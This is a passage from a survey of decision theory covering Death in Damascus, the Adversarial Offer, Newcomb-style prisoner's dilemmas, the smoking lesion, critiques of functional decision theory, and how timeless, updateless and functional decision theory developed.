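A recent proposal does not need the bridging premise, because it treats the logical decision theories as advice about commitment. It leaves open whether one-boxing is rational in itself. An agent cannot foresee every problem in which she will wish she had bound herself, so under the proposal she makes one general commitment now, to do in any such problem what she would have bound herself to do. She will then one-box with any predictor who studies her afterwards. As with the program that rewrites itself at noon, the argument does not extend to predictors who studied her earlier, but defenders of the proposal think nobody has modelled ordinary people closely enough for this to matter. A more serious doubt is whether people can bind themselves just by resolving to. Oesterheld and Conitzer are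 certain that humans cannot do so at will, and Kavka's agent has the same difficulty.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper based a decision problem on an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, the city listed in Death's appointment book all along, and Death finds him there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the book is based on a perfect prediction of where the agent will go. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. Since she will die in either city, staying and saving the money seems obviously right.

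CDT does not give this simple answer, because it treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she is sure she will stay, she expects Death in Damascus, and CDT recommends fleeing. If she is sure she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo, and CDT recommends staying. Neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that CDT no longer ranks it best once she is certain of making it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. As Arbital's *Death in Damascus* explains, an agent who keeps revising her choice based on her latest impulse will switch back and forth between staying and fleeing.

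Joyce's answer is that the agent should deliberate until her beliefs settle. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) illustrates the procedure with an example, given here with the dollar amounts multiplied by a thousand. The agent starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, or $899,000. Because she considers herself rational, she takes this result as evidence that she is more likely to flee than she thought, and so that Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. She adjusts her probabilities a little and recalculates, repeating the process until she is 50.05% confident that she will stay. Both options are then worth $499,500, so she has no reason to adjust her probabilities again.

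At that point Joyce permits either choice. Arntzenius, who defends a similar procedure, thinks CDT then tells the agent only what to believe about her choice. On Joyce's view, she may pay $1,000 to die in Aleppo. She may also decide by some mental equivalent of a coin toss, but Death can foresee that result too.

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed makes the problem sharper by offering the agent a truly random coin. Fleeing is now free. For $1 she can let the coin choose her city, and although Death can foresee whether she will buy it, he cannot foresee how it will land. Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has a 50% chance of surviving. Let d be her probability that Death is in Damascus. CDT gives these values:

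- Staying: (1 − d) × $1,000,000
- Fleeing: d × $1,000,000
- Buying the coin: 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1, which comes to $499,999

Whatever d is, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth at least $500,000, so under CDT she declines to pay $1 for a 50% chance of $1,000,000. Joyce's procedure doesn't change this, because it leads her to a d of 0.5, at which staying and fleeing are each worth $1 more than the coin.

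In a blog post on Ahmed's paper *Dicing with death*, Schwarz explains why CDT seems to have this result. An undecided agent is 50% confident that staying would save her and 50% confident that going to Aleppo would. The coin does not affect where Death is, so by causal standards it gives her no better chance of survival than she already has. A causal decision theorist could say that the coin's appeal comes from again mistaking evidence for influence.

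This reply is harder to defend here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty still thinks she was right to take both, but someone who declines the coin and walks to either city will believe, once she knows where she is going, that the other city would have saved her. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin in practice, although they allow that some version of CDT might recommend buying it.

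They therefore add a case meant to cover every standard version of CDT. Survival is now worth $1,000, and staying or fleeing is free. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 because she gets to speak with the gods, but surviving is worth −$1 because of the cost of the climb. Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either Damascus or Aleppo than on Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. CDT's followers die with nothing, while a climber dies with $500. The case is more general than Ahmed's but less independent of Newcomb's problem, because it too offers a dominated act that is correlated with a better outcome, and a two-boxer already refuses such acts.

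### An offer designed to make CDT lose money

Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a case in which an agent could walk away but CDT recommends paying. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. The day before the sale, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not purchase. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. Whichever box the buyer chooses therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, which makes it worth $0.75 on average, $0.25 less than he pays.

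CDT nevertheless recommends buying a box. Before he chooses, the buyer assigns probabilities to the seller having predicted that he would buy the first box, the second or neither. Each box is empty only if she predicted that he would buy it, and she cannot have predicted both, so at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing the money. By CDT's calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, a profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth less than he paid for it.

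A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He knows he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday, CDT treats that purchase as an event to forecast, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

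Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is worse than the inconsistency over precommitment. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes because the agent can affect the contents of the box before the scan but not after it. Here, no comparable event happens between Monday and Tuesday. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz grants that some forms of CDT violate the principle that any plan one can rationally choose can rationally be carried out.

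*Frustration and Delay* describes a related case that also depends on the difference between present and future choices. A brain scan has determined which of two boxes the agent will ultimately take, and $1,000,000 has been placed in the other. She may choose now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. Under CDT, at least one box has an expected value of $500,000 or more if she takes it now, whereas if she waits, she can expect to pick the empty one. CDT therefore tells her to turn down the $1,000 and choose now, but the box she takes is empty anyway, so she ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had waited.

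### How causal decision theorists can answer

One objection is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough to set up the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any accuracy above 50% is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. At 60% accuracy, for example, the prize could be $2.25. CDT would then value one of the boxes at $1.125 or more, while the buyer would receive only $0.90 on average. Many people are predictable enough. According to its website, a rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

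Ratification gives no answer as long as the seller can predict the buyer, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he is certain he will buy one box, he should prefer the other. If he is certain he will buy neither, he should expect both to be full and prefer to buy one. With a coin the seller can't predict, he could choose each box half the time and make a profit. But she might leave both boxes empty whenever she expects him to toss a coin, and then randomizing is not ratifiable either.

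In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a form of CDT on which an option must maximize expected utility by the agent's beliefs at the time of choice, not just by those held before deliberating. He sees no appeal in the idea that one should buy a box. On his view, the buyer cannot rationally settle on either box or on declining, and should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks it is intuitively better not to buy, but he can also understand the view that rationality then neither permits nor forbids any option.

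Schwarz's reply rebuts the charge that CDT must recommend the purchase. But in the most important case, where the seller can fully predict the buyer, the reply either relies on an intuition or offers no guidance. The same limitation would apply to Ahmed's coin, since Death can foresee how an agent without a coin will end her indecision.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two other ways of revising CDT. One is to follow the policy CDT would have committed to at the outset. This avoids the certain loss of $0.20, because a policy of refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel, but it does not help with the original one-day offer. It also makes Newcomb's problem depend on irrelevant history. If the agent had to decide the day before the scan whether to eat a peppermint, the outset would fall before the prediction, and the revised theory would recommend one-boxing. Without that earlier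 decision, it would recommend two-boxing.

The other revision drops the assumption that the buyer has one definite probability for each possible prediction. He considers several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so he declines both. He would also buy Ahmed's coin, which is worth $499,999 wherever Death is. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, and this buyer refuses both. But the revision lets a causal decision theorist avoid both losses without accepting one-boxing.

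## Dependence between a choice and its prediction

EDT takes account of every correlation between an act and an outcome, while CDT takes account only of what the act causes. On logical decision theories, an agent should consider what her act causes and also anything that matches her choice because it results from the same reasoning, even if her choice does not cause it. The simplest example involves two prisoners who think alike and has no predictor.

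### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each also receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves his $1,000. Taking the $1,000 counts as defecting and leaving it as cooperating. Each prisoner faces the same four payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

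Lewis removes the remaining difference step by step. A prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about the agent either, because a machine could fill the box based on the outcome of any process that could support a prediction. It could, for example, put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The replica can be imperfect, and the easiest one to find is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

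Lewis applies the 50.05% threshold to the average of the probability that the replica matches the agent if she takes the $1,000 and the probability that it matches her if she leaves it. A predictor can therefore meet the threshold while being much more accurate for one kind of chooser than for the other. If he correctly predicts 95% of one-boxers but only 10% of two-boxers, the average is 52.5%, and the expected value under EDT is $950,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing.

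Lewis concluded that the view that it is rational to one-box with a reliable predictor is the same as the view that it is rational to cooperate with a like-minded prisoner. He rejected this view because he thought the dominance argument holds no matter how alike the prisoners are.

Nozick had already described the extreme case, in which the prisoners are twins who reason in exactly the same way. If both follow CDT, both defect and get $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperating because it would be evidence that the twin has cooperated too. FDT recommends it for a different reason. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, a follower of FDT asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if that reasoning leads to cooperating and $1,000 if it leads to defecting.

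Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, instead counts the twins' dilemma as a case where rational people end up worse off than irrational ones. He adds that an agent can cooperate without following FDT. If each twin cared as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, both would stay silent under CDT. Such concern may explain why cooperation appeals to people, but it changes the problem, in which each twin cares only about herself.

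### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be nearly sure that the other does too, even if their designs differ and no signal passes between them. A little doubt remains because the observer may have misread the display or a cosmic ray may have disturbed a circuit, but if both calculators are working properly, they cannot give different answers.

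Subjunctive dependence is the relation between two systems whose behaviour matches because both compute, or model, the same function. A function is a rule that gives one output for each input. For an agent, the input is her beliefs and goals, and the output is a choice. The twins compute the same function. Newcomb's predictor need not compute it himself, but his model of the agent gives the same answers. If the model is imperfect or the agent is partly random, the dependence is weaker but does not disappear.

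Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on the display both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Had the scribe chosen a green one, the colour of the Tokyo calculator would have been no different.

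Subjunctive dependence is harder to distinguish from a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, and in Newcomb's problem the agent's earlier state of mind leads to both the prediction and the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. These would also give the same answers, so the match does not depend on a shared history. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still deny that subjunctive dependence should guide choice, since pressing keys on one calculator has no effect on the other.

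Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT relies on subjunctive dependence in the same way that CDT relies on causal dependence. A follower of CDT imagines changing only her act and its effects, while a follower of FDT imagines changing only the output of her decision function and everything that depends on that output. This doesn't require her to believe in backward causation.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without it get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot observe whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with the insight that one can turn Newcomb's problem into this one just by renaming its parts:

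| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposition to one-box, or to two-box | No lesion, or lesion |
| Taking one box, or both | Refraining, or smoking |
| Prediction of one-boxing, or of two-boxing | No cancer, or cancer |
| Full box, or empty box | Survival, or death |

In the renamed model, everyone who smokes has the lesion and no one else does. Under EDT, refraining is therefore worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same figures as for one-boxing and two-boxing with a 99% accurate predictor. Under CDT, smoking is better by $1,000 whatever the probability of cancer, the same margin as for two-boxing. The two problems are equivalent under either theory, so a follower of EDT one-boxes and refrains, while a follower of CDT two-boxes and smokes.

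FDT can separate the two problems because it tracks what depends on the agent's decision function, which the renaming leaves out. Its followers represent a problem as a graph, with arrows running from each thing to whatever depends on it. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of the agent's decision function to both her act and the prediction, so if she imagines two-boxing, she must also imagine a different prediction. In the graph for the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from that output to her act but none runs to the cancer, because no model of her reasoning is involved in causing the disease. Her chance of cancer therefore stays the same when she imagines smoking. FDT recommends one-boxing in the first problem and smoking in the second.

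The complete graph also has to show how the lesion affects her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it affects her desires, so that smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she does not. She decides by the same method either way, but from different desires, so she could be running either of two decision functions and cannot tell which. Changing the output of the function that goes with a love of smoking does not change p, her probability of having the lesion, so it does not change her chance of cancer either. Smoking has the higher expected value, by p × $1,000, because that function controls her act only if she has the lesion.

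This model shows how odd the smoking lesion problem is, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused". They agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it is unrealistic for someone to choose without knowing her own desires. If she did know them, evidential decision theorists could use the "tickle defence", which says that her act would then give her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the problem is unfair to EDT, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The agent's beliefs could be accurate only if she unknowingly lived among people who decide differently from her.

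Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the smoking lesion problem only for its historical importance and advise philosophers to abandon it. It is therefore weak evidence that EDT is irrational, though they cite it as such evidence when answering the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They think a blackmail case raises the same difficulty for EDT without these faults. The lesion problem is still useful for illustrating what FDT holds fixed.

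### What dominance holds fixed

The argument that two-boxing dominates compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this means imagining that the act changes while the output of the function that produced it stays the same. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Even if the predictor is infallible, a two-boxer who has left with $1,000 will say that he would have left with nothing had he one-boxed, which would require the predictor to have made a mistake.

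They conclude that each theory has its own dominance principle, because each holds different things fixed. CDT holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, while FDT holds fixed the relations of subjunctive dependence, including the close match between the prediction and the act. Under FDT, switching from one box to two therefore makes the agent worse off. This applies even if she is almost certain that she will one-box and that the box is therefore full, because when she imagines taking the extra $1,000 as well, under FDT she imagines a box that is probably empty.

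With a predictor who can err, this does not show that one-boxing dominates in the usual sense. Schmidtz and Wright redrew the table to show that neither act dominates if one holds fixed the predictor's success rather than his prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares also stretch the term when they say that refraining from smoking "dominates" for EDT, since they mean only that refraining has the higher conditional expected utility. Their main point, which does not depend on this usage, is that one must first decide what to hold fixed, and that a causal decision theorist who appeals to dominance has already made that decision in CDT's favour.

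Schwarz asks what an agent would get if she took only an ordinary box that is in fact empty and whose contents she cannot change. By the normal rules of English, he says, she would get an empty box, and how well one-boxers do in the long run has no bearing on what that sentence means. He allows that with a very reliable predictor people can also hear the question as asking what the predictor would have foreseen, and on that reading she would get a million. But he finds the ordinary reading much more salient when the predictor is less reliable. He advises defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to say openly that they evaluate acts by supposing that FDT has a certain output. They would then have to argue that this supposition is the right guide to choice, because ordinary language would not support it.

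### When a predictor counts as a model

The recommendation to one-box depends on an arrow from the decision function to the prediction, and whether to draw that arrow depends on how the predictor works. The case for drawing it is clearest when the predictor simulates the agent, because he then runs her reasoning in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be a mental picture or notes on scratch paper, so a brain scan also justifies the arrow if he uses it to work out how she will reason. But if the scan only reveals a feature that one-boxers tend to have, such as the neural property E in Wells's example, it is more like a test for the lesion.

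Many predictions use no model of the agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, so a predictor needs to know only where someone comes from. She could also go by the agent's past choices, or paint the transparent box green because she knows the agent can hardly resist that colour. MacAskill thinks most ways of setting up a Newcomb problem are of this kind, since the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between choice and prediction in these cases as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. He thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the intuition to one-box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

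Some defenders of FDT accept the recommendation. One commenter replied to MacAskill that if nationality determines the contents, a Scot who takes both boxes still finds the million. Abram Demski, who also defends FDT, shared some of the concern but doubted that one should want to one-box with such a crude predictor. He suggested that a prediction based on a crude sign might still depend slightly on the choice. Suppose 10% of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they read as children. A Scot in this group who imagines choosing differently might have to imagine the whole group doing so, though that might not be enough to change the prediction.

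Accepting two-boxing here weakens the argument for FDT from payoffs. Suppose that 90 out of 100 Scots and 10 out of 100 English people one-box, and that the predictor fills the box only for Scots. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. A defender of FDT who recommends two-boxing has to explain this gap as Wells would, by pointing to something the richer players had whatever they chose. She can add that the problem is unfair because the payoff depends on nationality and not on what the player would do. But a causal decision theorist says much the same about the brain scan in the standard problem. The difference between the two cases is subjunctive dependence, so the argument from payoffs cannot show that this kind of dependence matters.

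MacAskill also argues that the line between a predictor and a statistical sign is arbitrary. Suppose some physical condition makes people one-box and also, by a separate route, puts money in their boxes. FDT treats it like the lesion and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone observes the condition, predicts that it will lead to one-boxing and fills the box. FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing, though it is unclear why adding an observer should matter so much. The observer might also understand only part of what she is doing. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which the condition itself gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation, which he finds very implausible.

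One reply is that an observer alone makes no difference, because FDT recommends two-boxing whenever the condition does not depend on the agent's decision function, whether or not anyone looks at it. Another is that sudden changes of advice are common in decision theory. As the price of a hotel room rises, at some point one more cent makes another hotel the better choice. This second reply answers the objection if dependence is a matter of degree or of probability. If the agent thinks there is some chance that the prediction depends on her function, one-boxing gradually becomes more attractive as that chance rises, and the two acts have nearly equal value when the advice changes. If dependence is all or nothing and the agent is sure of the facts, the change is much harder to defend, because the value of one-boxing then jumps by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

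MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when we would not expect one. If the sign has its usual meaning, the calculator adds the numbers and outputs the negative of the sum. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the calculator does ordinary addition in a different notation. He thinks nothing beyond our interpretation settles which description is right. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another. Most accounts of physical computation also imply that a single process computes very many functions at once. If part of the American economy happened to match FDT's structure, a follower of FDT would have to imagine the economy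 changing with her choice of boxes.

A commenter answered the calculator example by pointing out that the two machines have the same structure. An agent whose simulation answers in French can match her "two-box" with its "deux boîtes" and compare the results, because she needs to know only which output corresponds to which, not what the symbols mean. This reply does not rule out accidental matches such as the economy. Demski agreed that a good theory of computation must exclude these, and that FDT does not yet have one. He thinks we need such a theory anyway, for instance to decide whether an organism is suffering, if that depends on what its brain computes. The objection is therefore less damaging to someone who already believes that there are facts about computation, but it still shows that FDT requires more than its rivals do. Lewis was willing to count beads on an abacus or marks on paper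 as a replica of a person, but he needed only a correlation between the replica's choice and the person's, and the same is true of an evidential decision theorist.

### What the chooser may know

EDT also has trouble with a predictor who relies on statistical signs, because it recommends two-boxing to anyone who knows what sign the predictor uses and whether she has it, as in Wells's Bluecomb case. In 2018 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged believers in Newcomb problems to describe one fully and explain how a rational chooser could have the probabilities it requires. The statistician Radford Neal takes up this challenge in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), using only methods available today.

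His central condition is that, given either choice, nothing the participant knows about herself, the set-up or her deliberation may change her probability that the prediction is correct. He uses a game show imagined by Viger, Hefer and Viger to show how easily a story can violate this condition. The predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is one and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty.

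Neal then describes a predictor who sorts people by traits such as birthplace, height and brain volume, after finding out how often each group one-boxes. Suppose there are two groups, and the larger contains 80% of the population. In the larger group 5% of people one-box, and in the smaller group 55% do. If she predicts the more common choice in each group, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If she instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 13.9% of the larger one, she correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. To collect the data, she would have to deceive many people into thinking they were already facing a proven predictor.

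Whether the participant can trust this accuracy depends on what she knows:

- If she knows her group and how often the predictor expects its members to one-box, her own choice tells her nothing new. EDT and CDT then both recommend two-boxing.
- If she does not know her group, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant, her probability that the prediction is correct equals the overall accuracy.
- If she knows her group but not how its members choose, her choice is a small piece of evidence about them, and so about the prediction.

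In the last situation, with an overall accuracy of 70%, two groups of equal size and no prior opinion about either, her probability that the prediction is correct should be exactly 70%. If one group contains 80% of the population, it should be about 72% for someone in that group and 63% for someone in the other. Strong prior opinions can distort it much more. In one of Neal's examples, a participant should give a correct prediction a probability of 77% if she one-boxes but only 29% if she two-boxes. This violates his condition, but the average of 53% is still high enough for EDT and CDT to disagree by Lewis's test.

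Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to his condition. A participant might believe that an unusual religious upbringing makes her unlike the rest of her group, or think of a clever argument for two-boxing and doubt that anyone could have foreseen it. The predictor can reduce this risk by keeping the categories secret or making them narrow. Neal concludes that real Newcomb problems are possible and hopes that seeing how the predictions are made will convince people to take both boxes.

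Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction, by contrast, would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is right that anything working in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too. The participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, and he argues that even CDT would then recommend one-boxing. If FDT ignores statistical signs, it agrees with CDT about both of his predictors, and only EDT recommends one-boxing with the predictor who sorts people into groups. CDT and FDT still disagree about the twin prisoners, because each twin knows which prisoner she is.

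## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Nozick favoured two-boxing, but he left one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from Joe's case. Most of them agree that Joe should not choose his career to get good news about his father's disease. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, someone could do well in both cases by following CDT in Joe's case and EDT in Newcomb's problem. She would still need a reason for switching. The founders of timeless, updateless and functional decision theory wanted a single rule that recommends one-boxing and still ignores mere symptoms.

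### How the theories developed

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) argued that minds and their choices are mechanisms in a deterministic universe. Yudkowsky and Soares list him among their forerunners and credit him with a version of the transparent-box problem in which the predictor puts in the million only if she expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

Much of the later work appeared on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. That summer, its members were discussing his timeless decision theory (TDT), although he had not published it. Wei Dai saw little hope that he would publish it soon, so he combined ideas from the blog into his own proposal, which later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarized TDT six days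 after Dai's post. Its one-sentence version begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a computer program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and must return an output. Choosing an output means comparing what would follow if S returned each one on X. The choice affects any program that runs S as a subroutine. It also affects programs that run a different but logically equivalent subroutine, because equivalent subroutines always give the same answers. Dai calls this second kind of effect a logical consequence, and "logical decision theory" is a common name for any theory that takes such effects into account. He treats the physical world as a program that may run S, or something equivalent to it, in several places.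 In Newcomb's problem, these places include the agent's head and the predictor's model of her.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) reached a similar view by extending causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an ordinary diagram, two events that do not influence each other should be independent once their common causes are fully known. Yudkowsky's counterexample has one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both. She knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 but has not worked out which, and gives each a probability of 50%. If the two screens were independent, the chance of the first number appearing in Mongolia and the second on Neptune would be 25%, and she should gladly pay ten cents for a bet that paid $100 on this result. She should refuse the bet, because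 she knows the screens will match.

To represent this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both screens. He adds a similar node for the result of the agent's deliberation, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. The new nodes represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation, which can remain even when one knows everything about the machines. He does not claim that abstract numbers physically act on circuits.

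*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) singled out two recent insights, logical counterfactuals and policy selection. Logical counterfactuals concern what would be true if a procedure gave a different output. Policy selection means choosing a whole policy instead of a single act. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew on these insights for FDT. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of their article, they call the theory functional because it treats an agent as a deterministic function from goals and observations to acts. Even an agent who randomizes fits this description if one of her inputs is a random number.

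### One output or a whole policy

The theories differ in what the agent supposes to be different when she compares her options, and in what she does with her observations:

| | What she supposes different | What she does with an observation |
|---|---|---|
| **TDT** | The output of the computation she is running | Updates her beliefs on it before comparing outputs |
| **UDT, 2009** | Her program's output for the input she received | Uses it to identify which output to choose, but keeps her initial probabilities |
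| **UDT, revised 2010** | Her whole policy | Looks up what the best policy says to do, but keeps her initial probabilities |
| **FDT, 2017 formula** | Her decision function's output for what she observed | Uses it to identify which output to choose, but does not condition on it |

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives a formula for TDT that weights each outcome by the probability that it would follow if "this computation" output a given act, conditional on the "rest of universe". A follower of TDT thus treats what she has learned as settled and then considers different outputs.

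Dai illustrates the alternative with counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for the $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Suppose he is never wrong and the coin has landed heads. If she updates on this, paying leaves her with nothing and refusing leaves her with $100, so she refuses. If she keeps the initial probabilities, the values are:

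- Paying on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100, or $5,050
- Refusing on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100, or $100

UDT therefore recommends paying, even though the agent can see that the coin landed heads. An agent following CDT or EDT would refuse at this point, although she would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this inconsistency as one reason to look for another theory.

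An agent that keeps its initial probabilities can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. An agent following UDT evaluates each prediction rule across all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could be drawn. The best rule is to give red a probability equal to the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent gives red a probability of 4/9. An agent that updates its probabilities would do the same. The two differ only when the UDT agent's output in one situation affects what it gets in another, as in counterfactual mugging.

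Dai revised his theory in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy. This matters when copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose a machine copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy presses a red or a blue button, and both win $10 if they press different ones. If each copy considers only the output for its own number, the best choice depends on what the other does, and two copies that reason alike may both press red. If they compare whole policies, both can see that "red on 1, blue on 2" wins. The reverse policy is equally good, but they will choose the same one if they break ties in the same way.

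*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out the revised procedure. Before looking at any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. She then follows the best mapping, whatever input arrives. This form of UDT always recommends the policy that is globally optimal according to the agent's initial beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that compares policies. They use the simpler formula in their paper because, as far as they can tell, the two versions differ only in problems with several agents.

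### The three rules

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT in a common form. Each tells the agent to choose the act a for which one of these quantities is highest:

- **EDT:** E(V | act = a, x)
- **CDT:** E(V | do(act = a), x)
- **FDT:** E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". P is the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and x is what she has observed. G is her map of what depends on what. For CDT it contains only causal arrows, while for FDT it also has arrows from a function's output to whatever computes or models that function. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the FDT procedure when it runs on those three inputs. In the standard Newcomb problem she observes nothing relevant, so x drops out.

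To apply Pearl's do operator, the agent sets one variable in her model to a chosen value and cuts the arrows leading into it, so that she draws no conclusions about its causes. She then recalculates the probabilities of all the variables she can reach by following the arrows out of it. All other variables keep their old probabilities.

In a causal map of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the box. Under CDT, she sets her act to one-boxing with the do operator, which cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act and changes only her winnings. Under EDT, she conditions on one-boxing, so she also infers that she probably has a one-boxer's predisposition and that the box is therefore probably full. In FDT's map, the output of her decision function replaces her predisposition, and she sets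 that output. This changes both her act and the prediction. FDT thus agrees with EDT that the box is probably full if she one-boxes, but it calculates this as CDT does, by setting a variable and tracing the effects forwards.

All three rules agree when everything correlated with an act is correlated only because the act causes it. Most everyday choices are roughly like this, so distinguishing the rules requires cases with predictors, twins or common causes.

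Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervening with their cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence to her that a ray has struck. Under EDT she therefore values taking the $100 at −$900 and takes the $1, which makes her belief about herself accurate. Under CDT and FDT she takes the $100, because supposing that she takes it does not make a cosmic ray any more likely. The example requires an agent who starts with a very strange belief about herself, but it shows how EDT could sustain that belief.

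They also make the stronger claim that a follower of EDT who is certain she will perform an act must perform it, since she cannot condition on an alternative with zero probability. Schwarz rejects this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Many philosophers think that such conditional probabilities can be defined, and even if they can't be, he sees no reason to rank an act with a defined value above one whose value is undefined.

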